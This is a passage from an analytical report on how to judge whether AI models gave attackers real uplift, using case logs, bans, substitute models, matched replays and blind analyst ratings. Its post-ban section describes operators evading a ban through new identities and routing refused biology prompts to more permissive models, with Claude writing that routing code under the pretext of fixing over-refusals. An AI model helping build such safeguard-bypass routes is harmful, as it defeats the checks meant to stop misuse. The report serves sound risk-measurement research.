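In seven of the nine models, the leading AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm. Neither low-skilled nor highly skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and for the first three, the language models often predicted less uplift than people did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The main weakness is that benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, so experts have to guess how those capabilities change criminals' behavior.

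Case evidence could replace some of that guesswork. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk assessments need to consider how attackers adopt AI as well as what models can do. Published cases and logs can show which steps attackers use a model for, how many targets they attempt and whether they switch tools after a refusal. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe how another team analyzed more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks. Experts then identified bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the team measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required.

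Cases are a much worse source for estimating the chance that a step succeeds, because so many failures go unrecorded. Trials are better for this if their participants and conditions are close enough to those of real attackers. Estimating the number of attackers from cases also requires an estimate of how many the companies missed. Researchers who add case evidence to the experts' estimates risk counting it twice, since the experts have probably read the same reports.

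Case evidence may be more useful for checking a risk model's predictions. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses don't change, researchers know they need to review the model. They also note that little data exists on harm that can be directly linked to AI. Data on total losses is easier to find, but losses also depend on how well victims defend themselves, so steady losses could mean that AI added little or that defenders kept up.

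## What further evidence would show that the AI made the difference?

Neither Carl's log nor a published trial can settle whether he needed the model to break into the retailer's server. For more evidence, an investigator could examine his work from before he had AI, see what he does when he loses the model, find out what he could have used instead, have similar people attempt a harmless version of the attack, and ask several analysts to rate his skill without telling them how the case turned out.

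### The actor's work before AI

Carl's record from before he had the model is the closest available comparison for what he could do without it. If old forum posts show that he spent two years trying and failing to break into servers, a success within a month of opening his account suggests that the model helped. Finding no record of earlier attempts is much weaker evidence, because he may have used another name or never tried.

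Earlier work can also count against uplift. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account that used Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance vendor. In February 2023, before Claude was available to the public, journalists had described an S2T sales brochure whose listed capabilities closely matched what Anthropic saw. Sales brochures aren't always honest, but if this one was, S2T could already do this kind of work, and Claude probably made it faster or cheaper.

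Another case suggests a large saving in labour. Anthropic says a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The company doesn't say how many investigations the old teams produced or how thorough they were, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Even a good record of earlier work can mislead, because people gain experience and free hacking tools improve. Comparing people who adopt AI with similar people who haven't, over the same period, helps to separate these effects from AI's. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* made this kind of matched comparison with data on more than 100,000 software developers. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Similarly,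 an investigator who counted Carl's scripts before and after he had AI might find far more uplift than one who counted his break-ins.

### Refusals, outages and bans

Most research on reliance observes people while they have access to a language model. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) had office workers keep diaries through four days without one, on the theory that people notice how much they rely on a technology when it fails. Investigators can't run such a study on criminals, but refusals, outages and bans sometimes create a similar test.

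An outage gives a fairer comparison than a refusal or a ban because it affects everyone at once, whatever they are doing. A refusal affects the most alarming requests, and a ban comes when a company has already noticed something. But an outage may last only a few hours, and a user's decision to wait that long is weak evidence that they needed the AI.

A longer interruption began in Italy on 1 April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian developers' public activity on the coding site GitHub with that of developers in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half from an average of 2.4%, then recovered after two working days. Their total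 activity did not change significantly. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky think the developers lost time setting them up.

A later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work, although they resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced developers produced more and better work after the ban, which *Beyond Code* (2025) describes as a sign that ChatGPT had been holding them back.

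An interruption test requires knowing that the interruption worked. It wouldn't be safe to conclude from the first two days alone that Italian developers depended on ChatGPT, or from their work a week later that they didn't need it, because many may have been using it again by then.

### Two operations that survived a ban

Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through business partners with zero-data-retention agreements.

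After the ban, the developer changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer had presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

The case is good evidence of substitution, but only for some tasks. Other models would accept the biology prompts that Claude refused, though Anthropic doesn't report how good their answers were. For software development, the operator created new identities and returned to Claude. That suggests the operator preferred Claude to the alternatives, although it doesn't show that the alternatives couldn't have done the work.

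The chikungunya research also continued after the ban, and Claude helped edit its write-ups. Because the researchers never clearly lost access to Claude, we can't tell from their progress what they would have achieved without it. Some of that progress may have come from laboratory work that didn't involve any model.

The Malian case shows how the benefit of a model can outlast access to it. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude for most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform can identify speakers by voice, infer secret meetings and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted the design and programming, but the finished platform stayed in use because it ran on local machines with a local model.

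The platform still works, but this shows only that nobody needs Claude to run it. The consultant may still have needed Claude to build it. If Ben lost his chatbot today, his photo-renaming script would still work tomorrow, even though he couldn't have written it alone. New work would be a better test. If a mobile network changed its equipment, quickly adapting the platform without AI would be evidence of the consultant's skill, and a long failure to repair it would be evidence of dependence, but Anthropic reports neither.

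If an actor continues after a ban, that doesn't prove the first model added nothing. The actor may have switched to another model, kept what the first one produced, learned from it, or carried on more slowly. Stopping doesn't prove that the actor depended on the model either, because someone who could continue alone may stop for fear of arrest.

### Was there a substitute?

A substitute matters only if it existed at the time, the actor could have used it, and it worked well enough. A company can test part of this by giving the actor's requests to other models that were available that month. The test becomes less realistic after the first reply, because the actor would have responded differently to a different answer. It also can't show whether the actor knew about the other model or would have thought of using it.

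Investigators need to check whether either traditional methods or a rival AI model could have replaced the AI that the attacker used. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) limits the "marginal risk" of AI to threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. An attack might meet that definition because no traditional method would have worked, even if five rival models could have helped equally well.

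In one of Anthropic's espionage cases, an operator aligned with the Chinese government spoke no Arabic but used Claude to approach people in Syria, in the local dialect, as possible informants on Uyghur armed units. This is unusually clear evidence that the operator lacked a skill, but translation software existed long before chatbots, and a government can hire interpreters. Claude also checked the messages for dialect and military terms while playing an Arabic-speaking expert, which ordinary translation software can't do. An interpreter could have done this too, so Claude may have saved the operator the cost of hiring one without making the operation possible.

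### Similar people attempting a safe equivalent

In a matched replay, researchers recruit people whose tested skill resembles the actor's and ask them to attempt a harmless copy of the task. For Carl's case, they could build an imitation of the retailer's server and randomly assign people to work with the model he used, with another model, or with only web search. The replay can use the task, deadline and alternatives from the case, unlike a general trial.

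The main weakness is that researchers have to estimate Carl's skill before they can recruit people like him. If he is a network engineer and they recruit beginners, the replay will exaggerate how much he needed the model. They also have to give volunteers as many targets as he had. If Carl tried 50 servers and got into one, giving each volunteer only one server would be unfair to the group without AI, who might also have found an easier target among 50.

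A replay should use the same model version and safeguards Carl had, because using newer agents, like those Sperisen and colleagues tested, could greatly overstate the help he got. But the right version may no longer be available. For example, the influenza researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic deprecated it, so outside researchers might be unable to replay that case.

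Volunteers may also resist working without AI, as many of METR's developers did. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which volunteers had the model, but this can be hard to hide. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, for example, access to AI raised the share of answers containing step-by-step lists by 22 percentage points. Checking whether a volunteer got into the server, rather than grading a written attack plan, avoids this problem.

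*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. The researchers came to this view after trying their laboratory protocol on volunteers. Description is useful for a single case. If everyone without AI gets stuck at the step the model did for Carl, investigators learn what the model may have supplied. But to claim that Carl would probably have failed without the model, they also need success rates, which a small replay can estimate only roughly.

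### Blind ratings by several analysts

An investigator who already believes that Carl is a beginner may see ignorance in every short prompt. A study of digital forensic examiners by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror suggests that this danger is real. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that background information biased the observations of the study's 53 examiners, who came from eight countries, and that they were not very consistent with one another. Berney-Edwards's *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?* explains that the examiners found more or less evidence on a hard drive depending on what they had heard about the case.

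To reduce this bias, a company could give Carl's messages to several analysts who don't know the outcome, his nationality or the original investigator's opinion. They should first read his messages without the model's replies, as Palta and colleagues had users' expertise graded only from the users' own words. Each analyst should rate Carl's skill independently and be free to answer "not enough evidence". The company could also include transcripts from people whose skill has been tested, to check whether the analysts can tell experts from beginners.

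The company should then publish how closely the analysts agreed. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education specialists rated people's collaboration skills from conversations with AI teammates. The specialists had a detailed scoring guide and could decline to give a score, but their agreement was only moderate, with kappa between 0.45 and 0.64. The AI also steered many of these conversations to bring out the skills being rated. Misuse logs lack that advantage, so analysts reading Carl's log might well agree less.

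High agreement would not prove that the ratings were right. If Carl pretended to be a beginner, five analysts could all believe him.

### Carl's case from claim to conclusion

Suppose that the company's first draft says, "Carl, an unskilled attacker, could not have broken into the server without our model." The log supports the claim that the model wrote most of the code. The investigator then carries out the five checks, with these invented results:

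- **Earlier work:** A year before, Carl asked on a forum how to run two ready-made attack tools and gave up on both.
- **Interruption:** When the model refused a request on day 20, Carl returned the next day with working code from an unknown source.
- **Substitute:** An open-weight model available that month can write code for four of the five steps in the attack.
- **Replay:** Of ten similar people in each group, seven succeed with Carl's model, five with the open-weight model and one with web search only.
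- **Blind ratings:** Four of five analysts rate Carl a beginner, and one answers "not enough evidence".

The forum posts and ratings make it likely that Carl had little skill, although he could have learned a lot in a year. The code he brought on day 20 is harder to interpret because he may have written it himself, got it from a friend or generated it with another model. If he wrote it, he was more skilled than the analysts thought, and the replay used people who didn't match his skill level.

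If the replay matched Carl well, its success rates imply a probability of at least (0.7 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.86, that he needed the model when the alternative was web search. However, the web search group had only ten people, so its true success rate could be as high as about 45%, which would reduce the lower bound to 0.36. When the alternative is the open-weight model, the lower bound is only (0.7 − 0.5)/0.7, or about 0.29, and a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance.

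The investigator can therefore have high confidence that Carl relied on the model, moderate confidence that he would have failed within 30 days using only web search, and low confidence that he needed this company's model. The company should replace "could not have" with "probably would not have, without this or another AI model". If the investigator later learned that a friend had written the code from day 20, the investigator would also have to be less confident that Carl would have failed using only web search, because he would have had a skilled person to ask.

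### A minimum published record

Companies can't run a replay for every case, but they could publish enough information for readers to judge how strong a claim is. Six fields would cover most of it.

| Field | What to publish | A gap it would fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | The alternative to the model and the time allowed | Many claims compare an attack with what was possible "a year ago" |
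| Observed skill evidence | What the operator wrote or did, separate from the model's output, and how often | The sample questions from North Korean workers came without counts |
| Rival explanations | Other plausible readings and the evidence against them | The ransomware seller may have been delegating to save time |
| Missing data | Known gaps, such as other models, accounts and periods | Nobody outside knows how well other models answered the virologists |
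| Confidence | Separate levels for use, dependence and failure without AI | "Apparent dependency" became "complete dependency" in the same report |
| Outcome | What the actor achieved, including failures, and who confirmed it | It is unclear whether any of the 17 extortion victims paid |

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, requires coders to support their entries with exact quotations from the source material and lets them answer "unknown" for many fields. AI companies could adopt similar rules. They often can't publish prompts, since these may expose victims or help imitators, but they could keep the supporting passage on file for an outside auditor and publish a paraphrase. This would make it harder to present an impression from the case summary as a fact in the conclusions.

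### Shared records and privacy

In their report on RAND's hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. They also want governments to require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. A database could combine evidence that different organisations hold, since an AI company has Carl's prompts while the retailer's investigators know what happened on the server. It could also show when operators replace one model with another. Anthropic found the Kenyan propaganda account through a tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform, but neither company's log alone would show how the operator's work changed between models.

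To show what attackers would have done without AI, the database would need to include the fields above and cover failed attempts as well as notable successes. Correlations between misuse and attacks wouldn't show this. Getting people to fill in the fields may be the hardest part. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the public AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but most contained only basic information.

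Privacy also limits what companies can share. Logs may contain stolen records, passwords and the work of innocent people on the same account. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases because the people involved are working scientists and it doesn't claim they meant harm. But removing identities makes it harder to follow one person from a banned account to another company's model, as a substitution test requires. An independent body could match the accounts confidentially and publish only what changed after the switch, but it would still have no conversations from services that don't store them.

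### Logs collected outside AI companies

Some logs already cover many companies' models. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 sessions from CAI, an open-source program that lets language models run hacking tools. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops CAI, collected the logs between March 2025 and May 2026. The logs contain 26 million prompts, along with the models' replies, the tools' output and failed steps.

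These logs could help with interruption and substitution tests because CAI users often try several models on the same task. Researchers could look at what users do after a model refuses, and whether a second model gets them past a problem that stopped the first. Sessions entered the collection whether or not anyone suspected the user of misuse, so the collection avoids one of the filters that shape AI companies' published cases.

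However, this dataset also leaves out some users. CAI sends logs to Alias Robotics unless the user turns this off, as a careful criminal presumably would. About 68,000 sessions, or 30%, come from unidentified users or administrator accounts, which Mayoral-Vilches says are typically laboratory machines and automated tests. Simple rules label 20% of the prompts as showing attacker intent, but a student doing a practice exercise can type the same words as a criminal.

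Mayoral-Vilches presents one session as an example of "observable criminal-capability uplift". In about an hour and a half, an operator told the model to scout an application, exploit it, steal data and set up hidden access. The published prompts show what the operator asked for, but not whether the attack worked or what the operator could have done alone. The prompts also switch between payment limits, cloud systems and PDF files, so they may have come from a list of test prompts. Without a baseline or a measure of the operator's skill, the session shows that the operator used the model, but not that the model made the operator more capable.

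Privacy restricts this collection too. Mayoral-Vilches found passwords, access keys or similar secrets in the prompts of 1,059 sessions. Alias Robotics collects the logs under the "legitimate interest" provision of European data protection law and shares them only with partner organisations and selected customers. It first removes the fields that link each session to a user, which protects users but prevents researchers from comparing a person's early and later work.

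No amount of such data would show how people perform without AI, because every session involves a model. Alias Robotics could make the logs much more useful by asking some users to take a skills test and attempt a few tasks without AI. With those users' consent, researchers could compare what each person can do alone with the traces they leave when using a model, and use the results to estimate the likelihood ratios that investigators now have to guess.
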